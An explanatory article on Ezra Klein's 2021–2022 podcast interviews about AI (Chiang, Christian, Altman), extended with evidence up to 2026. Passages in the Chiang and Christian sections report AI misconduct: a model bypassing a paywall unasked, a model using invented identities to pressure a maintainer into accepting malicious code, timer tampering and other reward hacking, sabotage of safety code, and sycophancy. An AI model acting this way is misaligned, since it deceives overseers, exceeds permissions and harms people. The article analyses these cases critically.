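# The Ezra Klein Show on AI, 2021 to 2022

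## The show and its host at the start of 2021

*The Ezra Klein Show* is an interview podcast that The New York Times has published since January 2021. Its host, Ezra Klein, is an American journalist known for explaining public policy. In the show's first year at the Times, he interviewed four people about artificial intelligence: Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer; Brian Christian, the author of a book on how machine learning goes wrong; Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI; and Holden Karnofsky, who had spent his career working out where charitable donations do the most good. Together, the conversations covered who would control AI, what it would do to work and incomes, and how dangerous it might become. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought these questions to a mass audience, until November 2022.

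This account of the conversations is based on the show's published notes, the guests' own writing and talks, and short passages that other commentators have quoted. The show notes list only some of what a conversation covered, so a topic missing from them may still have been discussed.

### From policy blogging to the Times

Klein started as a lone blogger in the mid-2000s, then wrote for The American Prospect and The Washington Post, where he ran a policy site called Wonkblog. In 2014 he left the Post to co-found Vox, a news site focused on explaining the background to events, and he hosted an earlier version of the podcast there. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, covered this history in a March 2021 interview with him.

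At Vox, Klein also helped start Future Perfect, a section that draws on effective altruism to choose what to cover, and got its seed money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its followers rank problems by how many people or animals they affect, how badly, and whether more money or effort would help. This approach had led parts of the movement from malaria nets to factory farming, engineered pandemics and the long-run dangers of AI. Klein told 80,000 Hours that he did not always agree with how the movement ranked problems, but he thought newsrooms should employ people who look at the world through effective altruism, much as political reporters look at it through politics.

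The Times announced his hiring in November 2020. It wanted a politics writer, and the memo quoted in The Daily Beast's *Vox Co-Founder Ezra Klein Leaving for The New York Times* said he would help the audience "navigate the political future". The show's standing description, in the episode list of The New York Times' *The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), mentions conversations about climate change, markets, the Republican Party, psychedelics and the treatment of animals. It does not mention AI, though it includes the question of what science fiction understands about the present that other people miss. A later program note, Cal Performances' *Ezra Klein*, gives the show's audience as more than half a million downloads per episode.

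### What AI could do in early 2021

The best-known AI system of the time was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. GPT-3 was new in that it could often do a task without further training if a user described it in plain English or gave two or three worked examples. It could draft a passable news item, translate a paragraph or write a few lines of working code. It also invented facts, became incoherent in longer texts and made arithmetic errors with numbers of more than a few digits. Few people had tried it, since developers had to apply to OpenAI for access. The AI systems that affected the most people in 2021 worked in the background, ranking social media posts or scoring credit applications.

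None of this was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. AGI was OpenAI's stated goal, but informed people disagreed about whether anyone would reach it and whether a program like GPT-3 was a step toward it. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, asked Klein to suppose that GPT-3 led to technology that could replace human workers on a vast scale, and that hardly anybody had prepared. Klein shared the worry that the issue was neglected, though he still spoke of general AI as something people might or might not ever invent.

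### Klein's view in March 2021

Klein had asked to come on the program to talk about how effective altruism might influence what the media cover. He had been publishing at the Times for about a month and was still deciding what his column and podcast should be about.

Wiblin worried that people would look back in twenty years and see that they had argued about Donald Trump while machines came close to doing almost every job better than humans. Klein would not use Trump as the example, because what a president does matters, but he too feared that journalists were "missing the thread of our own era". He instead compared tax policy with CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. American newspapers had spent many words on whether the top tax rate should be a few points higher or lower, and he doubted that later generations would find this more interesting than the moment people began to take control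 of human evolution.

His explanation was mostly about institutions. Taxes have congressional committees, think tanks, lobbyists and reporters who already know the subject, and together they produce a steady supply of things to report. AI had very little of this. In Congress it was a sub-topic for minor technology committees, in the executive branch it was nobody's particular job, and outside government Klein could point to a couple of research groups in the Bay Area and Oxford. Controversy makes the imbalance worse, because organized interests fight over what is happening now and journalists cover those fights. Klein was sure that AI would matter more over the next ten or fifteen years than marginal changes in taxation, but he admitted that he had no simple way to choose among AI, CRISPR, lab-grown meat and antibiotic resistance.

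Klein said he went back and forth on AI. He set aside the question of AI that could destroy the world, but said AI that could take a lot of jobs was coming and in certain respects had already arrived. He gave no figures and Wiblin did not ask for any, so the remark is better evidence of what Klein thought people should pay attention to than of what was happening in the labor market in 2021.

Klein even thought that existential risk from AI, the possibility that it might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next twenty years. He was careful not to say that it got too much funding. Readers enjoy stories about superintelligent computers that might kill them, and Klein likened these to news reports from just before the *Terminator* films begin. He wanted ordinary beat reporting on AI, and attributed its absence to newspapers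 having plenty of people who knew Congress but few who knew AI.

Klein wanted "a better theory of technology" from his own side of politics. He thought progressives distrusted technology partly because it had made some people billionaires and partly because so many people were unhappy with the social media platforms they used. He understood the distrust, but he did not see how the politics of climate change, animal suffering, inequality or the dignity of work could succeed without large technical advances. The theory he wanted would cover what technology can do, how government can direct money and energy toward it, and how to deal with the damage, including lost jobs. He expected that without such a theory, progressives would be overwhelmed by changes they had not thought about and would respond badly.

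His most developed example was meat. Start-ups funded by venture capital were developing plant-based and cell-based substitutes in secret and competing for the market. Klein proposed that the federal government put $5 billion or $10 billion into the research over ten years, through a body such as the National Science Foundation, so that any company could build on the findings. On AI, he only asked how to direct it and how to regulate it. The meat proposal suggests he liked the idea of the public paying for part of the research and no single firm owning the results.

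Klein and Wiblin also differed over how far ahead politics should look. Wiblin felt that public debate had too little sense of how good the world could be in a few hundred years. Klein thought this was hard to say to people who had lost their work or had not hugged their parents for a year. He said they stop listening and get angry. He preferred a horizon of five or ten years. Over ten or fifteen years, he thought, AI could either lead to "yawning inequality" or help a lot of people quickly, and politics could influence which. That period ends between 2031 and 2036, so the question is still open.

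He was nonetheless friendly to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and wanted to be its ally in public debate. His main reservation was about what he called "mathematical blackmail", the argument that if the future might hold an endless number of people, then even the tiniest improvement in its prospects seems to outweigh anything anyone could do today. Klein doubted that people understood well enough how to bring about such improvements. He also borrowed an argument from Dylan Matthews, a writer at Future Perfect, that spending $5 billion on a child allowance might turn out to be a better long-run investment than spending it on a longtermist project, because healthier and better-educated children will be able to work with the resources available in thirty years.

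Probabilities made him uneasy too. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* includes a table of best guesses at the odds of various catastrophes, and Klein saw some discipline in writing such guesses down. But he thought many readers find a figure like 1 in 30 far more convincing than "a low but real chance", even when there are no data behind it. He named synthetic biological weapons as a long-run threat that deserved much more attention. One attraction of the example was that people can worry about these weapons without first settling whether general AI is possible.

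The pandemic had left Klein unsure how a journalist should treat warnings, and he had no rule to offer a young reporter. Vox had run several pieces on the danger of a pandemic, but its staff did not immediately recognize the coronavirus as that danger. They had called experts, as reporters usually do, and for some time public health experts played the threat down. Klein roughly estimated that this way of reporting gets 19 things out of 20 right and fails badly on the twentieth, when the experts fail too. But people who spot an unusual danger early are often wrong about many others, and readers may stop listening to a columnist who raises every alarm. When Wiblin listed AI among the dangers that might deserve more worry after Covid, Klein answered "yes and no".

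He had also not yet read the book that would have helped most, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. Wiblin mentioned that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its distant dangers used to be at odds, but that their research had begun to converge, as the book describes. Klein said that everyone he trusted had recommended it and that he needed to read it. Less than three months later, he interviewed Christian. *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), a notice from the Berkeley research center CHAI, quotes Klein calling it the best book he had read on AI's key technical and moral questions.

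### The AI episodes

The main episodes that bear on AI before ChatGPT are these.

| Date | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | Ted Chiang, science fiction writer | Whether people should fear AI or what other people will do with it |
| 4 June 2021 | Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem* | How governments and companies use machine learning, and how it goes wrong |
| 11 June 2021 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | The wealth AI might create, and who would get it |
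| 5 October 2021 | Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | How to do the most good, and why this century may be unusually important |
| 9 August 2022 | William MacAskill, philosopher | The case for longtermism |

The Times listed thirty episodes between 31 August and 21 December 2021, and none has AI in its title. Karnofsky's episode, "How to Do the Most Good", is linked to AI through his "Most Important Century" essays, to which the Times's notes for the episode refer listeners. Klein then took paternity leave and returned to the show on 11 January 2022.

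Other episodes may also have dealt with AI. The New York Times' notes for *The Ezra Klein Show* from 21 January to 15 February 2022 and from 3 June to 5 August describe none on the subject, but those periods cover only about a quarter of the year, which is too little to conclude that the show rarely covered AI in 2022.

The show repeated two of its 2021 conversations. Chiang's first ran under a headline saying that he "doesn't fear AI". When it ran again on 28 December 2021, in The New York Times' *Best Of* (2021), the headline said that he fears capitalism instead. Christian's ran again on 20 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, as "Is A.I. the Problem? Or Are We?" The new introduction, in The New York Times' *Best Of* (2022), listed some of that year's AI developments, including the image generator DALL-E 2, ChatGPT, Cicero, and "a flurry of self-driving cars".

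## Ted Chiang and Brian Christian: is the danger in the machine or in its users?

Ted Chiang came on the show in March 2021. He had published two collections of stories in twenty years, and one of the stories became the film *Arrival*. The notes to the episode, *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI*, mention free will, magic, and superheroes who fight crime but ignore injustice. People still repeat his remark, which Boing Boing quoted at the time, that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism." Chiang thought the same of technology in general. In his view, people worry about how capitalism will use a technology against them, and technology and capitalism have grown so close that it is hard to tell them apart.

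### What Chiang's remark claims

Chiang's remark can be read as explaining why people are afraid. Someone who dreads AI at work is probably picturing a manager with a reason to cut staff, and would worry less if the savings went toward shorter hours. On this reading, the claim is modest because he said "most", and a good survey could test it.

It can also be a claim about where the danger lies, which would mean that AI would be fairly safe under a better economic system. The context encourages this reading, because Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang was answering a question about whether to fear superintelligent AI that copies itself. But the reason people are afraid can differ from the actual source of danger, so evidence about their fears does not settle how dangerous AI is.

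Chiang had come closer to making the claim about danger in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". In a standard thought experiment, a superintelligent machine pursues some trivial goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Chiang thought such a machine sounded like a corporation. He suggested that technology billionaires expected AI to be ruthless because they were ruthless themselves.

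The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines would both pursue a target and ignore any human values it left out, but he did not see how that made the machines less dangerous. He compared Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because the Hollywood celebrities who warn about it work in an industry with its own scandals. Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked out the case that superintelligent AI is dangerous before Silicon Valley took it up.

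Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang. They thought he was writing about capitalism, using AI as an illustration, and had never meant to show that AI was safe. One added that the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI put profit first, so making companies less single-minded would also make AI safer. This is a better argument than the one about billionaires' psychology, because it explains how capitalism could cause the danger. Another reader objected that every economic system sets targets that don't match what people want, and that systems that use state force more freely probably do worse.

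The security expert Bruce Schneier has taken Chiang's side for some years. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) recommended a later essay in which Chiang asks how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, the consultancy, and helping companies cut costs at other people's expense. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) stated the position most clearly. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could leave each doctor more time with patients, or managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens.

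The claim about danger is much less convincing for a system that misbehaves in ways its owner never wanted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to reports of two such incidents involving Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In one, Claude was working on an internal statistics project and got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. In the other, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a version called Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

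Anthropic's investors had no obvious way to gain from either incident. Competition may explain why a company builds such systems quickly, but public ownership would not remove the problem. Schneier and Sanders admire Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built together. Its developers have no profit to make, but they could still train it badly. A reader of the essay also pointed out that the ability to break into computers is dangerous whoever has it, and that giving models away gives more people that ability. Chiang's remark therefore fits the example of the doctors well but is a poor general account of what could go wrong.

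His greater worry was about what people will do to AI. The episode's title, "Look at How We Treat Animals," points to the reason. People already keep enormous numbers of animals for profit, even though the animals can suffer, and an AI that could suffer would be property too. Chiang had explored this in his 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which a company sells digital creatures that learn as children do, and then goes out of business. The few owners who have raised their creatures for years cannot afford to move them to newer software, and the firm offering them money wants to sell copies of the creatures as sexual partners. The market puts the creatures in danger even though their owners are mostly kind. The argument only applies to AI that has experiences of its own, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine does.

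### Can computers make themselves smarter?

Chiang also had a technical reason not to fear superintelligence. That same month he published "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" in The New Yorker, and Locus' *Blinks* (2021) listed the essay and the interview together. The essay discusses the intelligence explosion, a supposed process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, each step faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too.

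Chiang compared this to the ontological argument, an attempt to prove God's existence from the definition of God. Anyone can define a machine that improves itself without limit, but the definition does not show that such a machine is possible.

Chiang's most concrete argument is about compilers, the programs that turn the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can use it to compile its own code. If it is good at producing fast programs, the result is a faster compiler. But this works only once, because the faster compiler produces the same output as before. Somebody has to think of a better way to compile to improve it further.

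He also doubted that a system could keep getting better at everything. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* highlighted his question about how far anyone can optimize a system for every possible situation, including ones it has never encountered. Chiang expected some improvement, but not the unlimited improvement that an intelligence explosion needs. He accepted that human civilization as a whole improves itself, because inventions such as writing help later generations think and invent more. But that takes many people, and a machine as clever as one person would add only one more mind. *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog reply from April 2021, agreed with most of this but thought there might be more than one way to get there.

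The best evidence on the question so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast in the year from October 2025 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models.

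These figures are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

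Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much more in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Her calculation goes like this:

- A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to provide all the extra speed. Suppose each used to provide half of the progress. Algorithms would then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
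- Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times the labor.
- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

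Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If it is roughly right, Chiang's title was wrong, taken literally, because computers are now doing a good deal to make the next computers smarter. The compiler comparison now looks weak too, because the gains at Anthropic have continued for a year.

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so progress at a steady two times the old pace would not be enough. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discusses this difference in *Updates from METR report* (2026). The findings count against the extreme view that extra research labor hardly helps unless compute grows faster too. They do not test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. He now thinks an explosion is more likely than he did before, but that it "could still go either way".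 Two researchers writing for METR (2026) in July had reached a similar position. They listed reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but found none of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Two of Chiang's doubts remain. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, so it was still measuring people working with very good tools, much as in Chiang's account of civilization. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so his question about generality is still open. His point about needing many minds is weaker now, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model.

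In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Christian and the badly chosen target

Brian Christian's book explains how a system can do harm that nobody intended. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users want, not merely what they specified. According to The New York Times's notes to Christian's episode, the phrase comes from economics, where it describes incentives that don't match the goals behind them. For example, a company that pays its salespeople by the number of contracts signed will get bad contracts as well as good ones. The notes also refer listeners to a 1960 article by the mathematician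 Norbert Wiener, who warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

One of the opening examples in Christian's book is a boat race. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a video game in which boats race around a course. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more of it. The researchers wanted the boat to win, but a beginner almost never wins, so it would learn nothing from a reward given only for winning. They used the game's score instead, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished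 the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

The program correctly maximized the score, as the researchers had told it to. The score had seemed a good substitute for winning only because human players who collect points also tend to finish. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time and had nothing to gain from the boat catching fire, so Chiang's remark does not cover this problem either.

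Current models have the same problem on tasks that matter more. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, tampered with the timer so that it always showed a fast result. When the evaluators asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. The program steering the boat had no concept of a race, but o3 could apparently tell what people wanted and cheated anyway. Explaining the goal more clearly may therefore not be enough.

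Training a model to cheat can also lead it to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tests where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code meant for safety research, which the training had never rewarded. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly didn't misbehave elsewhere.

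Chiang's and Christian's views are closest in the case of flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it praised almost anything users wrote. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. The reward was misspecified, but it was also close to what a business would choose to keep customers coming back. Schneier and Sanders find that the major models of 2026 still flatter people far more than other people do, and they blame developers for choosing to please users. One of their readers disagreed and thought flattery was built into programs that predict text. Both explanations may be partly right, but the GPT-4o episode shows that the choice of reward can make flattery much worse. Christian and Klein also discussed how AI developers plan to make a profit, which Klein called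 an "all-important question".

### Scores that decide who goes to jail

The episode first ran as "If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?", a title that puts the responsibility on people. One example in Christian's book is the risk scores that American courts use. In Broward County, Florida, judges deciding whom to release before trial could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were fair because a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants.

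Both sides had their figures right. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 people, the police will rearrest 48 people in the first group and 24 in the second. A program correctly flags three quarters of them, which is 36 people and 18. If flagged people in both groups have a 60% chance of rearrest, the program must flag 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second, so it wrongly flags 24 and 12. That is 46% of the people in the first group who would not be rearrested, but only 16% in the second. Researchers proved in 2016 that when rearrest rates differ, no score can avoid this kind of conflict unless prediction is perfect.

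Better engineering cannot remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. The target is also misspecified, because courts care about crime but the data record arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A neighborhood with more police has more arrests and higher scores, which keep more of its residents in jail. This is one way AI can reflect existing inequities and then "supercharge" them, as The New York Times puts it in the notes.

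Klein and Christian also discussed how to regulate algorithms that nobody fully understands. COMPAS was hard to regulate partly because the company kept its formula secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues showed that a few rules about age, sex and previous offenses, short enough to print on a card, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. A government could therefore require that decisions like bail use a model that a defendant can read and challenge. That option doesn't exist for large language models, because even their developers cannot trace most of what happens inside them. Regulators can still test how such a model behaves, much as ProPublica tested COMPAS from the outside, but a model can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested.

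The notes describe the problem of automation as "dignity loss" more than job loss. The distinction is useful because employment figures would leave out much of the damage. In Schneier and Sanders's example, four doctors lose their jobs, and the fifth keeps hers but no longer has time to listen to anyone. Payments like those Sam Altman was proposing could make up for the four lost salaries but would not help the fifth doctor or her patients.

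## Sam Altman on wealth, work and political power

Sam Altman proposed his payments in "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay from March 16, 2021, which led to his interview with Klein that June. Altman (2021) wrote that his work at OpenAI reminded him every day how large the coming economic change would be, and that most people would end up worse off if policy did not adapt.

### How everything gets cheaper

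Moore's Law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman thought AI could do something similar for housing, education, food and clothing. Labor is the main cost at many stages of production, so goods should get cheaper as machines take over the work. He imagined solar-powered robots building a house from materials found on the site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would also fall once robots could make more robots.

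But the price of labor is also a worker's wage. If that wage halves while prices fall by a quarter, the worker can buy a third less than before. The people who own the companies and the land receive the income that used to go to workers. Altman expected prices to fall and income to shift to owners at the same time, which is why he wanted a new tax as well as new technology.

Halving a price every two years for twenty years divides it by about a thousand, so a $300,000 house would cost less than $300. Altman admitted that this sounded utopian. He had also assumed that the buyer already owned the land, which in an expensive city can be most of the price. Nobody can make more land, and he expected its value to rise. In a later post, *Three Observations*, he wrote that the price of many goods would "eventually" fall dramatically but that the price of land might rise even more dramatically. Renters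 could therefore lose much of the benefit to landlords.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman's remedy was the American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash among all citizens over 18.

Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also thought people who own part of a company want it to succeed. Existing shareholders would own 2.5% less of the company each year, so after about 27 years they would have half of their original stake. They could still get richer if the company's value grew faster than their stake shrank.

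Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. His own inputs give almost the same answer:

- American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land, not counting buildings, about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, to $160 trillion.
- He took off 15% because the tax itself would make these assets less attractive. That leaves $136 trillion.
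- A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government collected from all its taxes in 2020.
- Divided among 250 million adults, this comes to $13,600.

About $8,500 of that would be shares and $5,100 would be cash. Without the assumed doubling, the total is only $6,800. The calculation also includes every American company, although the tax would exempt smaller ones. Altman wanted the full rate to apply only after the economy had grown by 50%. Growth of that size had last taken 13 years, so the payment would arrive on time only if AI made growth much faster.

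Altman hoped that the government could eventually abolish most other taxes. This is hard to reconcile with his plan, because the fund would give its money to citizens, leaving none of it for the army or Medicare.

### Would the winners agree to pay?

Klein noticed that Altman's essay promised enough wealth for everyone only "if we as a society manage it responsibly." In the notes to the episode *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*, Klein wrote that politics would decide between a "post-scarcity utopia" and a "feudal dystopia". He asked whether the people gaining the wealth and power would accept higher taxes or fight them "tooth-and-nail".

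Altman answered in the essay that the fund would be enormously popular, and so would the politicians who supported it. He compared the moment to the Great Depression, when Franklin Roosevelt created a safety net that had seemed impossible five years earlier. This explains why voters might want the fund, but not why the owners would let it pass. If Altman was right about AI, the owners would have more to spend on politics every year, while strikes would matter less because machines could do the workers' jobs, which is a reason to pass the law early. Altman wanted to start soon with small payments, which would give voters something to defend, but he left the full tax until the owners were much richer.

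Altman also worried that people would keep voting themselves more money, so he suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax. Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, has had the opposite problem. Since 2016, its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give because they needed the money for the state budget.

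Klein and Altman also discussed whether society should allow trillionaires. The essay offers "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", which would allow them. There were none in 2021, but according to *Elon Musk's $1.32 Trillion, to Scale* (2026), SpaceX's stock market listing has since made Musk the first, though SpaceX does much besides AI.

The notes also mention who pays for AI development, the dangers of the business models, the balance of power between countries and possible forms of global AI governance. Klein argued that progressives who favor technology would also need "a radical politics of equality", which is part of the theory of technology he had told 80,000 Hours he wanted. Altman's solution was to make everybody a capitalist, though Chiang had told Klein in March that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism.

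### What the AI safety crowd made of it

The interview drew a different kind of criticism on an internet forum whose members had worried about AI for years. One member quoted a passage in which Klein asked whether intelligent systems would be colonizing the universe in thirty years. Altman thought this would happen someday and that the exact date hardly mattered. He said people would help engineer their own descendants, or merge with them "or something", which seemed to him far more important than the tax rate.

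The forum member objected to the "or something" because whether such descendants would be good for anyone depends on how people build them, and Altman had passed over this despite being unusually well placed to influence it. Another member guessed that he did so because people who build software are used to products that do nothing impressive unless somebody works hard on them, so they may not expect a machine to become very capable at something nobody wanted. The boat in Christian's book, which learned to score points by driving in circles, is a small example of such a machine.

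The criticism was a little unfair as a judgment of Altman's views in general, since it rested on a short passage. Only months later, he was speaking about the need to align AI systems well before AGI. Another reader thought the episode had done more good than harm, because if it persuaded many people that AI might be extremely powerful within a decade, they would be easier to persuade that AI might also be dangerous.

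Altman mentioned a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Some readers had not known about it and tried to work out how OpenAI had trained it. ChatGPT came out of this line of work the following year.

Based on the interview, one reader predicted that in ten years they would choose an AI system over a paid tutor to learn a new undergraduate mathematics subject, and over a human for legal and medical advice.

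### A tax economist reads the plan

In January 2022 Altman defended the essay at a seminar held by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The other guest was William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. The transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), is the best record of the plan under expert questioning.

Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner, and he agreed that the income tax was the wrong tool because it falls increasingly on wages, which AI might shrink. But he worried about avoidance and administration. If the government taxes only companies and land, people will move money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes those too, somebody has to value each person's holdings every year, and governments tend to exempt whatever is hard to value.

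Altman answered that he had chosen companies and land partly because they are easier to tax. A listed company, for example, has a public share price. He didn't much mind if a billionaire bought a yacht, because a yacht does not grow in value. His answer deals well with yachts but less well with private companies, which have no daily share price. In the essay, he proposed letting large private companies postpone the tax for a limited time and then pay in cash if they still had not listed.

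Companies might also move abroad. Altman proposed taxing them according to how much of their revenue came from America. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on what they earn in the country. Altman hoped all countries would one day agree on a single rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream".

Gale was skeptical that everything could follow Moore's Law. A haircut takes about as long as it did three hundred years ago, and health care and education also depend heavily on people's time. Wages in such jobs have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so the services become relatively more expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. He thought Altman could still claim victory if half of the economy doubled its productivity every four years. He also worried about the speed of change. If driverless cars arrive over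 many years, drivers can retire or find other work, but if they arrive overnight, all drivers lose their jobs at once.

The economist Daniel Susskind raised the concern that people respect one another partly because everyone is seen to contribute, and that a society in which many live on dividends might lose this respect, which a payment cannot provide. Altman agreed that a basic income was at most half of the solution. He hoped people would make art and games, do things for their communities and help decide what values AI should have. He also expected new jobs, though many would seem frivolous today. Gale pointed to studies in which a basic income reduced work only slightly, and suggested combining it with a wage subsidy. Those studies tested whether people stop working when they have money, so they don't answer Susskind's question about what happens when nobody needs their work.

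Another participant, Zoe Cremer, asked Altman why he preferred spreading ownership to letting citizens make the decisions. He replied that both were necessary. The distinction matters because the fund would give each adult a tiny holding in thousands of companies, and such small shareholders rarely influence what a company does. The founders could therefore lose much of their wealth and still keep most of their power.

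A larger gap in Altman's proposal is that an American Equity Fund would pay nothing to workers in poorer countries, such as a garment worker in Bangladesh. Countries have often grown rich by starting with cheap labor, and AI could make that labor worthless. Altman guessed, with low confidence, that poor countries would gain most because goods would become so cheap. Gale expected resources to flow toward whichever countries were ahead.

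Altman asked the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

### The predictions so far

Altman's technological predictions have done well. His essay predicted that software would start reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years, and it was doing both long before March 2026. He expected AI companions within ten years, and by 2025 many rivals to OpenAI's chatbot were selling companionship. He thought new scientific discoveries by AI were decades away, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, describes AI as already accelerating scientific discovery.

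The forum reader's three forecasts run until 2031. They are about one person's preferences, so only that person can say whether they came true, but there is evidence on whether such preferences would be sensible.

Mathematics tutoring looks the most promising. In a trial that Google and the education company Eedi reported in late 2025, 165 pupils at British secondary schools got help by text message from either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. Human tutors checked the model's messages and approved about three quarters of them with almost no changes. Pupils who had used the model solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% of those who had only a human tutor. The trial was small and the pupils were not undergraduates, but it compared AI with the human tutors it might replace.

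Schneiders and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public how willing they would be to act on legal advice from a lawyer or a language model. When people didn't know which source the advice came from, they were more willing to act on the model's. That is close to what the forecast describes, but people's preference for the advice doesn't show that it was correct. Courts in several countries have caught people citing cases that an AI system had invented.

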